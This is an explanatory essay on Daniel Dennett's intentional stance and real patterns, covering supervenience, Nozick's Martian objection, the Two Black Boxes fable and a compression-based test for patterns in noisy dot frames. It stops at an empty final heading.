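# Real patterns and the objectivity of higher-level description

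## What does it mean to ask whether a higher-level description is objective?

People explain and predict one another's behavior by talking about beliefs and desires. Ann took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. Ann also consists of matter, and physics could in principle describe every movement of her arm without mentioning what she believed. Talk of her belief is a higher-level description, which leaves out physical detail and uses its own concepts. An engineer also uses one when treating water as a fluid and ignoring its molecules. To ask whether such a description is objective is to ask whether it picks out features that the world has anyway, or merely suits the creatures who use it.

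Much of the debate about beliefs concerns the work of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024). *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) contrasts two views. The first likens asking whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge to asking whether she has caught a virus, because there is an internal fact of the matter and outsiders can make good guesses about it. The second likens it to asking whether she has style or talent, where a sensible person answers that it depends on what you are interested in. Dennett thought both views were partly right. He called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but held that an observer can discern it only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction.

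### The three stances

That strategy is one of three, which Dennett called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a thing will do from its physical make-up, the forces acting on it and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the design stance ignores most of those details, assumes that the thing has a certain design, and predicts that it will behave as designed. To take the intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and expects it to act on them. ("Intentional" is a technical term here. It refers to the way beliefs and desires are about something, and does not mean "deliberate".)

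An alarm clock illustrates the design stance. Almost anyone can look at the dial and predict that the clock will ring at seven, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, or whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction is worthless, because the clock wasn't designed for such treatment. Dennett advises returning to the physical stance. Helium is liquid only below about −269 °C. At that temperature oil is solid and an ordinary battery delivers almost no current, so the physical prediction is that the clock won't ring at seven.

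Dennett illustrates the intentional stance with a chess computer. Its opponent predicts that the computer will not take a knight, reasoning that it knows the capture could lead to the loss of its rook and that it does not want to lose the rook.

Ten years earlier, in *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) had applied all three stances to the chess computer. Someone who knows the program can predict the next move by following its instructions. Someone who knows the hardware could in principle do so by tracing the input energy through the whole machine until it prints a reply, though Dennett thought this would be pointless. The best programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict in either way. An opponent therefore had to work out which move would be most rational, given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and the machine's information about the board.

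The easier methods rest on extra assumptions. A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine breaks down, and one from the intentional stance also fails if a weakness in the program leads it to choose a poor move. Only the physical stance can predict a breakdown, such as that the computer will not work with flood water in it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) therefore ranked physical predictions as the most reliable, followed by design predictions and then intentional ones, but he noted that the more reliable methods usually require an impractical amount of calculation. He estimated that in chess the intentional stance usually eliminates only about ninety per cent of the legal moves.

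The intentional stance can be applied so broadly that it becomes empty. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This story correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already, so the story adds no predictive power. Dennett therefore did not count the lectern as an "intentional system", a term he used for things whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in quantity.

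### Realisers, multiple realisability and supervenience

Suppose two alarm clocks, one with a spring and one with a battery, are both set for seven. Being set for seven is a higher-level state. In one clock, a wound spring and a certain arrangement of wheels produce it. In the other, a charged battery and a number stored on a chip do. Each of these physical states is a realiser, the particular physical state that produces the higher-level state on a given occasion. On what is perhaps the leading account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), a realiser is whatever fills the right causal role. The role here is to be brought about by someone turning a knob or pressing a button, and to make the alarm sound at seven. If physically different states can fill the role, the higher-level state is multiply realisable.

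Not every physical difference makes for a new realiser. In the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro count a digital and an analogue watch as two ways of realising a watch, because they keep time by different mechanisms, but not two analogue watches that differ only in the length of the minute hand. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which humans seem to have in virtue of the hippocampus and bees in virtue of quite different structures called mushroom bodies. By contrast, all water is H2O and all H2O is water.

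Properties of kind A supervene on properties of kind B if and only if two things cannot differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. This requires that such a pair be impossible, not just that none happens to exist. For example, if two alarm clocks matched down to the last atom, one could not be set for seven and the other for eight. Changing the alarm time requires changing something physical, such as the position of a wheel or the charge on a chip. Philosophers therefore say that the alarm time supervenes on the clock's physical state.

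The relation need not hold in reverse. The spring clock and the battery clock differ physically almost everywhere, yet both read seven. Karen Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, makes the same point about minds. If physicalism is true (roughly, the mental depends wholly on the physical), physical duplicates must be mental duplicates, but two people may feel the same pain while their brains differ in detail.

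The physical difference may also lie outside the thing itself. Bennett's example is a dollar bill. The printed shapes depend only on the arrangement of ink, but being a dollar also depends on who printed the bill and where, so a perfect copy can still be counterfeit. Some philosophers think that certain mental states likewise supervene on a person's surroundings together with the brain.

### Three senses of "objective"

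Heather Douglas distinguished eight senses of "objective" in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2013) and argued that none reduces to the others. Three senses matter for the dispute about belief, and they are easy to confuse.

A description may be objective in the sense that it is true whether or not anyone notices. For example, an alarm clock can be set for seven even when nobody is in the house.

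A description may also be objective in the sense that it is the same for every observer. In Shamik Dasgupta's example of salt and pepper on a table, which is to the right of which depends on one's point of view. A square, however, is a square for anyone who measures it correctly. The salt example shows that a description can be objective in one of these two senses but not the other. Relative to a particular chair, the salt is on the right even when the chair is empty and nobody notices, but the description does not hold from the chair opposite.

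Finally, a description may be objective in the sense that it does not depend on anyone's interests. In *Real Patterns* Dennett defined his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain all the socks he had ever lost. That point has a definite location whether or not anybody works it out, and everyone who calculates it correctly will get the same answer. But only a peculiar interest in Dennett's socks would lead anyone to single it out. A centre of gravity is also an abstract point, but physicists have a better reason to single it out, because it helps them represent real forces.

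Robert Nozick, quoted in The New York Review of Books, gave similar marks of an objective fact. People can reach it from different angles, they can agree about it, and it holds independently of their beliefs, desires, hopes and measurements. The last mark needs qualifying when the fact is itself about a belief. The fact that Ann believes it will rain depends on what Ann believes, so the independence required is from the beliefs and interests of whoever is describing her.

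Dennett did not claim all three kinds of objectivity for beliefs without qualification. He held that a pattern exists whether or not anyone can find the description that captures it. He also allowed that creatures with different senses or interests might see patterns that humans miss, and that two cultures might attribute different beliefs to the same person because they cared about different things. But he held that although people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, how well it would work if they did is not up to them.

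### Positions on belief

Realists about belief hold that people really have beliefs, and that whether someone has a particular belief does not depend on who is describing them. Jerry Fodor defended an especially strong form of realism, in which beliefs are structures in the brain written in an inner "language of thought". Instrumentalists regard talk of beliefs as a useful tool for prediction that need not be true. Eliminativists say that beliefs do not exist and that we will come to describe people in other terms instead. Dennett's example is Paul Churchland, who expects those terms to come from neuroscience.

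Dennett called his view mild realism. He argued that beliefs are real because belief talk captures a real pattern, even if no separate item in the brain corresponds to each belief. A real pattern, in his sense, is a regularity that permits a shorter description of some data than listing every element. He placed Donald Davidson slightly to the realist side of himself and Richard Rorty on the other side, because for Rorty the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders.

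Mild realism is easy to mistake for instrumentalism, and Dennett's early writing encouraged the mistake. In *Intentional Systems* he declined to say that the chess computer really has beliefs. He wrote that its opponent's calculation is the same whether we call them beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots". By 1981 he had admitted that he sometimes seemed to make belief depend on the observer, and he rejected that reading.

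Dennett's favourite comparison, between beliefs and centres of gravity, did not settle matters either. He recounts that Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are handy simplifications and that, strictly speaking, no two point masses are involved when the Earth and the Moon attract each other. Fred Dretske, a realist about centres of gravity, objected from the opposite side. Dennett took some comfort in being attacked from both directions, but he conceded that a pessimist would say his intermediate view needed more argument.

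### Two worries

Someone with little mechanical aptitude may find it convenient to suppose that a thermostat wants the room warmer and believes that it is too cold. An engineer who understands the mechanism doesn't need to suppose this. Dennett reports that Nozick proposed Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, and so would stand to us as the engineer stands to the thermostat. If such observers never have to mention beliefs, perhaps people count as believers only for observers with roughly human limitations. Whether people have beliefs would then depend on the observer. Dennett contests the argument's step from "this observer does not need beliefs in order to predict" to "for this observer there are no beliefs".

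The other worry comes from multiple realisability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, many philosophers have asserted that the physical states that realise the same pain may have no physical features in common. If this is also true of the belief that there is milk in the fridge, it is unclear what objective thing the word "belief" picks out beyond a long, miscellaneous list of physical states.

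For clocks, the answer is easy. People want to wake up on time and built both mechanisms for that purpose, which is what the two have in common. This answer does not work for beliefs if beliefs are supposed to be independent of anyone's interests. It also risks being circular, because wanting to wake up is itself one of the mental states whose status is in doubt.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, saw the variety in an animal's behaviour as a point in favour of belief talk. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and he doubted that physiology would reveal anything that unites those episodes and distinguishes them from behaviour unrelated to food. Describing the animal as wanting food does unite them, which is a good reason to keep the description. But Bennett's case for the description appeals to our interests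 as well as to the understanding and predictions it gives us, so his case does not show that the unity exists independently of those interests.

The two worries are separate. Even if every believer had the same kind of brain, a cleverer observer could still manage without attributing beliefs to them. We could also still ask what very different brains share when their owners believe the same thing, even if no cleverer observer were possible. A critic can also reject the premise of the worry about realisers, as Polger and Shapiro partly do, by denying that anyone has shown minds to be multiply realised as widely as philosophers have assumed.

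### Why supervenience is not enough

Even if the physical facts fix what everyone believes, it does not follow that beliefs are as objective as those facts, so this does not answer either worry. A supervenience claim states only that two sets of properties vary together in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it does not explain why they do, and that almost everyone accepts some version of the claim for minds, including Cartesian dualists, who take the mind to be a non-physical substance. Karen Bennett adds that supervenience can hold where nothing determines anything else. For example, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt today, because the arithmetic could not have been different.

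Supervenience does not remove the worry about a cleverer observer, because features that depend on a point of view can also supervene on physical facts. Whether the salt looks to be on the right supervenes on the physical arrangement of the salt, the pepper and the person looking. Similarly, if being a believer were only a matter of being something humans find it convenient to treat as a believer, that property would still supervene on the physical facts, provided those facts included the humans. The same is true of Bennett's dollar bill, which could not stop being a dollar without some physical difference somewhere, even though there would be no dollars without people who had a use for money.

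Supervenience guarantees that physically identical people in physically identical surroundings have the same beliefs. It does not explain what unites physically different people who share a belief, which was the worry about realisers. It also allows absurd groupings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being a haircut or a halibut, a property that supervenes on the two properties of being a haircut and being a halibut. Anyone who thinks that "belief" marks a more objective grouping than "haircut or halibut" needs something other than supervenience to explain the difference.

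## What is the Martian argument, and how does Dennett answer it?

In *True Believers*, Dennett defined a believer as a system "whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". He meant this as a complete account, so such a system needs no special kind of brain state to be a believer in the fullest sense. To find out what it believes, we look at which beliefs are in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour.

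The word "voluminously" is important to the definition. Using the intentional stance, we may be able to predict confidently that a trader will not buy utilities today, even if we cannot predict exactly which shares he will buy. Because such predictions leave out detail, we can also chain them together. Dennett imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this has ever happened, yet anyone can predict that the president would confer with the cabinet and suspend the secretary, that reporters would write about it, and that newspaper readers would send in letters about the resulting editorials. We can imagine no practical extension of physics or biology that would predict these events.

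The predictor also needs rules for choosing which beliefs and desires to attribute, because otherwise some combination would fit any behaviour. Dennett's main rule is to attribute belief in all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. For example, someone who watched a gun being loaded knows that it is loaded. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool rightly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The predictor starts with familiar desires, such as survival, food and comfort. It also begins by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate as the evidence requires.

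### The lectern

Dennett applied the stance very widely. It works on clams, which stay shut until they are convinced that danger has passed, and on apple trees, some varieties of which are more cautious than others about concluding that it is spring. It even works on lightning. An electrician told Dennett that he could protect a water pump by offering lightning a better path to the ground, because lightning always wants the best path but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. Dennett did not try to separate the things that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as if they did, because he thought the job would be endless unless someone ended it by decree. But then it is hard to see what the definition excludes, since it seems to include even a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world.

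Dennett answered that the lectern story adds no predictive power, because we tailored the beliefs and desires to fit what we already knew. With people, animals and computers, the stance often gives us predictive power that no other method does. This answer excludes the lectern, but it makes being a believer depend on which other methods the predictor has. A physicist who knew everything would have another method for predicting people too. Dennett recognised this problem and thought it intolerable that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one.

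Dennett could have ruled out the lectern without comparing the intentional stance with other methods. The lectern has had no experience from which it could learn its position, so his own rule gives us no reason to attribute the belief to it. The story also yields the same single prediction every day. If something counted as a believer only when beliefs chosen by rule let us make many different predictions about it, the lectern would fail however clever or limited the predictor was. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) moved partway towards this view in his reply to Mark Richard, who had argued that Dennett could not solve the lectern problem. He still maintained that the intentional stance has no advantage over the physical stance in predicting a lectern. But he added that the success of a vast number of generalisations justifies the stance, and that no single successful prediction counts for much.

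### Nozick's objection

Robert Nozick's objection imagines Martians who are cleverer observers than we are. Where we see brokers and bids on Wall Street, they see clouds of subatomic particles. As Dennett tells it, they can predict days in advance what ink marks will appear on the paper tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without needing the intentional stance or the design stance.

1. Something has beliefs only if the intentional stance gives a predictor power to predict it that the predictor could not get in another way.
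2. Human beings have no other way to predict one another so well.
3. The Martians could predict all human behaviour from physics alone.
4. Therefore people have beliefs relative to human predictors but not relative to Martian ones.
5. If something has a property relative to one observer and lacks it relative to a cleverer one, the property is not objective.
6. Therefore it is not an objective fact that people have beliefs.

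Dennett grants, for the sake of argument, that the Martians could predict everything we do, but he also wants beliefs to be objective. So he has to show either that the intentional stance would still give the Martians something they lack, or that it doesn't matter whether a particular predictor needs the stance.

### Would the stance succeed?

One reply is that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter. Dennett's discussion of astrology helps explain this. If we could reliably predict some people's futures from the date and hour of their birth, that would be a striking fact about them, even if no astrologer knew why the method worked. As far as we know, there are no such people, although plenty of predictors have adopted the method. Likewise, Martians who never attributed beliefs to anyone could discover that the humans who do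 so predict one another well.

The stance would also succeed with the lectern, since anyone who attributed those absurd beliefs to it would correctly predict that it will not move. To exclude the lectern, Dennett has to require that the stance add something, but he had explained what it adds in terms of human limitations. His reply therefore needs a measure of what the stance adds that is the same for humans and Martians. One candidate is how much one can predict from how little information. His 1991 definition of a real pattern provides a measure of this sort, because it depends on how briefly one can describe some data.

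Without such a measure, readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from the story. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the Martian case to show that intentionality is "somewhat observer-relative". The post allows that how well the stance models a system is an objective fact, but only from the point of view of a given observer. This is close to the reading Dennett tried to discourage.

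To use the intentional stance, a Martian would have to judge what a system ought to believe and what it would be rational for it to do. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an early critique that he later reprinted, notes that Dennett left these judgements to a future theory of rationality and, in the meantime, to common sense. A Martian with a different idea of what is rational might therefore use the stance and predict badly. The human version would still work, and the Martian could check this.

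### The stockbroker's order

Dennett also argued that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. Indefinitely many other movements, by him or by other people, could have had the same effect on the market. Dennett says that if the Martians do not see this, they have failed to see a real pattern.

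Dennett compares the order for 500 shares to a spark plug. Various devices can be screwed into the same socket without affecting the engine's performance, and anyone who does not realise this has not understood the engine. Society has "sockets" too, in which any of the many ways of ordering the shares will have much the same effect.

However, if the Martians can calculate what will happen when the broker moves his fingers one way, they can presumably calculate what would happen if he moved them another way. Suppose they work out the closing prices for every possible variation in his movements and voice. A cough or a different accent would leave the prices unchanged, but saying "five thousand" instead of "five hundred" might not. The Martians could then list all the variations that have the same effect as the original. With enough such tests, this list, produced by physics alone, would come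 to match what we call ordering 500 shares of General Motors.

The Martians would first have to decide what counts as the same effect. No two variations leave the world in exactly the same state, because each disturbs the air a little differently. The grouping appears only if the Martians compare something coarser, such as the ink marks on the tape. No law of physics singles out those marks, but once the Martians have chosen to compare them, which variations have the same effect does not depend on who does the calculation.

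Martians who never make such a list have missed a fact, and not only a way of grouping facts, because they don't know that a different movement would have left the prices as they were. The grouping also isn't just an observer's preference. The market responds in the same way to physically different orders, as the engine does to different plugs, whereas nothing in the market would respond to my sorting brokers by shoe size. Martians who do make the list know all this. At most they lack a shorter way of saying it, and perhaps an explanation of it.

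This is a problem for Dennett's further claim that the patterns can be described only from the intentional stance, which is false if the list counts as a description. But he does not need that claim to answer Nozick. If the Martians can reach the same grouping by a different route, that is evidence that the grouping is objective. Nozick himself thought that a mark of an objective fact is that people can reach it from different angles.

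A bigger gap in the argument is that an order is not a belief. A recording of the broker's voice could place the same order, even though a recording has no beliefs. To get from orders to beliefs, Dennett adds that there are "societal pivot points", where what people do depends on whether they believe or want a certain thing, and not on their other similarities or differences. Dennett gives no example here, but suppose that several brokers sell their General Motors shares because they believe the company is about to report a loss. One read it in a newspaper, another heard it from a colleague and a third noticed that a factory had closed. The Martians could change the newspaper's typeface without affecting the first broker's sale, but changing the word "loss" to "profit" would affect it.

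Beliefs are harder to sort in this way than orders are, because a belief has no fixed effect. A broker who expected a loss might keep his shares if he thought the price already reflected it. The Martians would also have to vary his other beliefs and his desires, and they would have no single outcome, like the ink marks, by which to sort the results. The stockbroker example therefore shows that a physicist could overlook an objective higher-level pattern, but it gives weaker support to the claim that beliefs form such a pattern.

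### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett offers a way to argue directly for beliefs. He asks why we should not always prefer a chemical explanation of an animal's behaviour, given that chemical principles are deeper and more precise. According to Bennett, Dennett sometimes answers that we often do not know the chemical explanation, but this does not help against Nozick, whose Martians do know it. Another possible answer is that we need no justification, because we may look at an animal however we choose. Bennett thinks that much of Dennett's writing sounds like this, and that it infuriates some people.

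He recommends a stricter rule, which he calls the unity condition. Intentional concepts are legitimate only when they unify otherwise disparate episodes. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. We have no grounds for saying that it wants food, because one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover everything it does. Now suppose the animal's situations have nothing in common except that each is, or resembles, one in which it could do something to get food. Suppose also that its movements have nothing in common except that they tend to get it food when the situation is what it seems. In that case we do have grounds for saying that it wants food.

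This condition concerns the animal and its surroundings, not how clever the observer is. It excludes the lectern, which always does the same thing, and Bennett thinks it would also stop Dennett from "skidding down" to thermostats. If Dennett had used it instead of appealing to predictive power that we cannot get otherwise, Nozick's objection would have lost its first premise. But the Martians' long list of physical alternatives would cover the same episodes, so Bennett needs a reason to deny that the list unifies them too.

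### Two black boxes

In his reply to Richard, Dennett granted that some unimaginably long but finite list of physical conditions would match the entire predictive power of any intentional description. He pointed out that the same is true of "is a herbivore" and "is hemoglobin", and that the patterns these terms refer to are still real. He thought the list lacks an explanation, and to show this he referred to a story he considered an improvement on the Martian example.

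In Dennett's fable *Two Black Boxes* (1992), a wire connects two boxes. Box A has two buttons, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Pressing button *a* makes the red light flash and pressing button *b* makes the green light flash, with roughly one exception in a billion trials. Each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits down the wire. When scientists studying the boxes tamper with a string on its way, the amber light almost always flashes. They open both boxes, find a supercomputer in each, and trace every step that leads from a string to a light. Yet they cannot say what the strings that turn on the red light have in common, and they can predict which light a new string will turn on only by working through everything box B would do with it.

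Then the two programmers who built the boxes turn up. Each had filled a computer with a huge store of true statements about the world. Button *a* makes box A choose a statement that it treats as true and send it in English, encoded as bits. Box B translates the statement into its own language and checks it against its own store. It flashes red for a true statement, green for a false one and amber for anything that isn't a well-formed English sentence. Anyone who knows this can write a string that will turn on the red light, such as "Houses are bigger than peanuts."

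The scientists in the fable gain a new ability to predict, but the Martians would not, because they could already calculate what box B will do with any string. Dennett claims that the Martians would gain an explanation. They would see from all their predictions that button *a* leads to red, but they could not explain this simple regularity without adopting the intentional stance.

A critic could reply that the Martians can explain the regularity physically. Both programmers lived in the same world, and the Martians could trace how light from the same houses and peanuts affected what each of them typed. But to turn billions of separate histories into one explanation, they would have to notice that matching entries in the two stores go back to the same features of the world, which is already close to noticing that the entries are about those features. Whether the separate histories alone would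 be enough depends on what explaining a regularity requires, and the Martians can't establish that by predicting what will happen.

In a postscript, Dennett concedes that some "utterly inscrutable" description of the bits, with no mention of meaning, would pick out all the strings that turn on the red light, but he denies that any such description could be compact or help anyone produce new examples. He says much the same is true of colour, and asks what all red things have in common. This comparison does not entirely help him, because on one familiar view red things vary physically and have in common only a similar effect on human eyes. Martians with different eyes would then have no use of their own for the category. It would be a fact that a tomato is red, but that fact would reflect the kind of observers we are, which is roughly what Nozick suspected about belief. The boxes suit Dennett's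 purpose better, because box B sorts the strings whether or not any scientist is watching.

### Mrs Gardner's telephone call

Dennett also imagined a contest in which a Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. From her side of the conversation, it appears that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle.

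The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate an enormous number of interactions about which the Earthling knows nothing. For example, the car avoids a collision by slowing down at an intersection five miles from the house, and the Martian has to work out the other vehicle's course over hundreds of metres. Dennett says the Earthling's performance would look like magic to anyone without the intentional stance, who couldn't explain how the Earthling knew that the person who got out of the car to buy the wine would get back in.

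When Dennett presented the paper in Oxford, an audience member pointed out that the Martian could also use physics to predict the Earthling. The Earthling's prediction would then not surprise the Martian, who would have foreseen every sound the Earthling made. Dennett accepted this in a note, but answered that the Martian would still be baffled that a machine so cut off from the relevant events could produce a true sentence about them.

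But the Earthling does have an indirect connection to the caller. What Mrs Gardner said depended on what the caller had told her, and the brain that controlled the caller's speech later controlled the car. By tracing both back to that brain, the Martian could explain why the Earthling's sentence came true on this occasion. It is harder to explain why the Earthling needed so little information. The reason is that the caller adjusts to what happens on the way. If the other vehicle had come from the left instead of the right, he would have braked at a different moment and still got home. If the first shop had been closed, he would probably have tried another.

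In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before Dennett's paper appeared in print, the computer scientist John McCarthy thought that Dennett's justification might be "overly pragmatist". He wanted an analysis of how beliefs are physically represented and of why we do not need detailed neurophysiology for some purposes. He remarked that most of this work would be compatible with the ancient Greek belief that thinking takes place in the liver. As part of an answer, he suggested that intentional systems have to be the way they are to achieve goals with limited information and computing ability.

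The Martian's bafflement alone does not show that the description it lacks must be in terms of beliefs and desires. If I leave a cup of hot tea on the table, I can predict that it will be at room temperature by evening. Martians who had no concept of temperature and reached the same result by following every molecule would be just as amazed at my success. The higher-level description they lacked would not be an intentional one. Perhaps the Martian in Mrs Gardner's kitchen needs only to see the caller as a self-correcting mechanism that will end up at the house with some wine.

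That description works for this one call. But if Mrs Gardner had asked for flowers, the Earthling would have predicted flowers, and the same goes for thousands of other possible requests. To match these predictions, the Martian would need a general method for predicting what the caller will try to do from what she says. We do this by working out what she wants and what he will believe she wants. The tea offers nothing comparable, so the variety of possible calls is a better argument for the intentional stance than the Martian's surprise at one of them.

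### How the Martians see themselves

Dennett pointed out a flaw in his own story. The Martian treats the Earthling as an opponent in a contest, and therefore as someone who believes the prediction and wants to win. A Martian who can see this pattern in one Earthling should be able to see it in the others. Dennett considered having the Earthling learn the Martians' language of modulated X-rays and disguise himself as a Martian. But he thought this might obscure the moral that intelligent beings cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and one another.

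He qualified this claim. Intelligent beings can take the physical stance towards themselves, but they must also take the intentional stance towards themselves, and towards their fellows if they want to learn what those fellows know. The Martians might therefore fail to recognise us as believers, but they must have the concept of a believer. In a note, Dennett asked whether there might be intelligent beings with no use for observing, predicting or communicating. He allowed that marvellous, invulnerable entities of that kind might exist, but could not see what would lead us to call them intelligent.

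He concluded from this that any intelligent beings must display such patterns, even if nobody else takes an interest in them. That does not follow from thinkers being unable to avoid the stance, because an unavoidable way of thinking may still be mistaken. Someone deciding what to have for lunch has to treat several choices as open, but this does not prove that the laws of nature leave more than one of them possible. Eliminativists would also object to the starting point. Saying that the Martians observe and theorise already describes them in intentional terms, which eliminativists expect us to replace one day.

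The reply is more useful against the premise that physical predictability is a reason to deny that we have beliefs. Martians who are good enough at physics to predict us could presumably predict one another too, so the premise would also give each Martian a reason to deny that the others have beliefs. According to Dennett, they cannot do that while they are trying to learn from one another. So they cannot consistently use their skill at physics as grounds for treating us as mere machinery. Nozick's objection could still be sound, even though the Martians cannot consistently raise it.

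### Are physical patterns any more objective?

Maraguat (2010), in *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, agrees with Dennett against Nozick but considers the argument only half of a satisfactory answer. Dennett has argued that intentional patterns are objective. A critic can accept this and still say that they are only patterns in the behaviour of things that, at bottom, have no intentions. Maraguat thinks Dennett should answer that critic by also arguing that physical patterns are no more objective than intentional ones.

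Maraguat applies the stockbroker argument to oxidation. Oxidation is a real pattern, and someone would miss it if they did not see how many of the atomic processes could have been different without preventing it. He also points out that the physical stance is less unified than it sounds. Dennett's own examples of physical prediction include a cook who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner, even though "pot" is not a term in fundamental physics.

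The comparison with oxidation is a good argument against Nozick's conclusion. The Martians could do without the concept of oxidation as easily as the concept of belief. If being dispensable to them made belief depend on the observer, rusting would depend on the observer too. It is more reasonable to reject the inference. But the comparison does not show that beliefs are as well defined as oxidation, or that a chemist's reasons for believing in oxidation also apply to belief.

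Maraguat also sees a drawback. If all patterns have the same status, perhaps they are all merely useful, and instrumentalism applies to everything, not just beliefs. He finds Dennett unwilling to go that far, because Dennett contrasts beliefs, as abstractions, with the "furniture" of the physical world.

Several critics have doubted that Dennett can call belief objective, given what he says elsewhere. Stich cites an earlier passage in which Dennett treats beliefs as "idealized fictions" that help us predict and explain actions. Lynne Rudder Baker, in *Instrumental Intentionality* (1989), argued that his instrumentalism about belief is incompatible with his physicalism, because his official theory conflicts with how he uses its key concepts.

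Critics found further material in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), where Dennett reprinted *True Believers*. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* (1993), describe the book's closing chapter as a sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no such things as beliefs, although talk of them is "practically indispensable". If Dennett could defend belief talk only on that ground, Nozick's objection would apply in full again, because the Martians do not have our practical limitations.

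Bennett suggests a distinction that reduces the conflict, between whether statements such as "Ann believes that it will rain" are objectively true and whether there are any such items as beliefs. We can do something for Ann's sake without supposing that there are objects called sakes. Nozick's objection concerns the first question, since it is about whether people are believers. Dennett could therefore deny that there are such items as beliefs and still hold that Martians who never made statements about what people believe would leave out something true about us.

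## What makes a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett turned to information theory, the mathematics of how short a message can be, to measure what the intentional stance adds. He began with printed dots, thinking he could show that his intermediate kind of realism was right about such simple cases and therefore quite possibly right about beliefs.

### Six frames of dots

Dennett wrote a program that printed six small pictures, which he called frames and labelled A to F. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black squares with white gaps between them. Dennett called this pattern "bar code".

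The program also added noise, which is the part of the data that a pattern description gets wrong or leaves out. Here we can treat it as the chance that the program flips a dot, printing white where bar code requires black or the reverse. Frames A and C have 25% noise, so about 225 dots in each are wrong, though a reader can still see the squares. Brons (2019) recreated the frames in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* and gives the noise as 1% in frame D and 50% in frame F. At 50%, each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so frame F looks just like the result of 900 coin tosses.

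Dennett resisted saying that frame F also contains bar code, hidden by the noise, though someone who knows where the frame came from may want to say so. He thought that a pattern must be something an observer could recognise, at least in principle, and he wanted to make "in principle" precise.

### The compression test

To send a frame to somebody who has not seen it, we could report the colour of each dot in order. This message is the bit map. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the bit map takes 900 bits for any frame. For frame D, we could send a shorter message by describing bar code and then listing the dots that differ from it, such as numbers 57 and 88. The receiver prints bar code, flips those dots and has an exact copy.

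The mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the general form of this idea in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a million repetitions of "01" make a string of two million digits, but a program of a few words can print it. Chaitin defined a string as random if its shortest program is about as long as the string. Dennett concluded that a real pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

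Very few frames have a description much shorter than 900 bits. There are 2<sup>900</sup> possible frames but fewer than 2<sup>890</sup> programs shorter than 890 bits, and each program prints at most one frame. So fewer than one frame in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

How we display the data affects what we notice much more than it affects the test. The black squares stand out because our eyes are good at detecting edges. Dennett imagined converting a noisy frame into hexadecimal, which replaces every four binary digits with one of sixteen symbols. If black is 1 and white is 0, a row without noise begins FFC00FFC00, and a patient reader would spot the repetition. At 25% noise, about two thirds of the symbols would be wrong and the text would look like gibberish. The pattern would still be there, because a program that prints the frame needs only a short extra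 instruction to print it in hexadecimal.

Knowledge also affects which patterns a person can see. Expert chess players can glance at a position from a real game and remember it accurately, but they do much worse when the same pieces are arranged at random. Novices find both boards equally hard. The experts recognize patterns in the real position that are also there for the novices to see.

### Why names do not help

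Three bits are enough to tell the six frames apart by letter, but we can't replace a frame's bit map with just its letter. Dennett argued that a name has to belong to a general system that could name any frame we might want to send. Such a system needs 2<sup>900</sup> different names, most of them about as long as the bit map. We could reserve the short names for our six frames, but the receiver would not know what "F" stood for unless we had already sent a copy of frame F, which takes 900 bits.

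The same trick could be hidden in a programming language. If a language had a built-in command for printing frame F, the shortest program for F would be tiny. The usual answer is that a program written in one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it, so the complexity of a string in the two languages never differs by more than the length of a translator, however long the string is. This limit doesn't help much with only 900 dots, because the translator may itself be longer than 900 bits. But Dennett described a frame as a window on an indefinitely larger world of data, and as the data grow, the choice of language matters less.

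### What the noise costs

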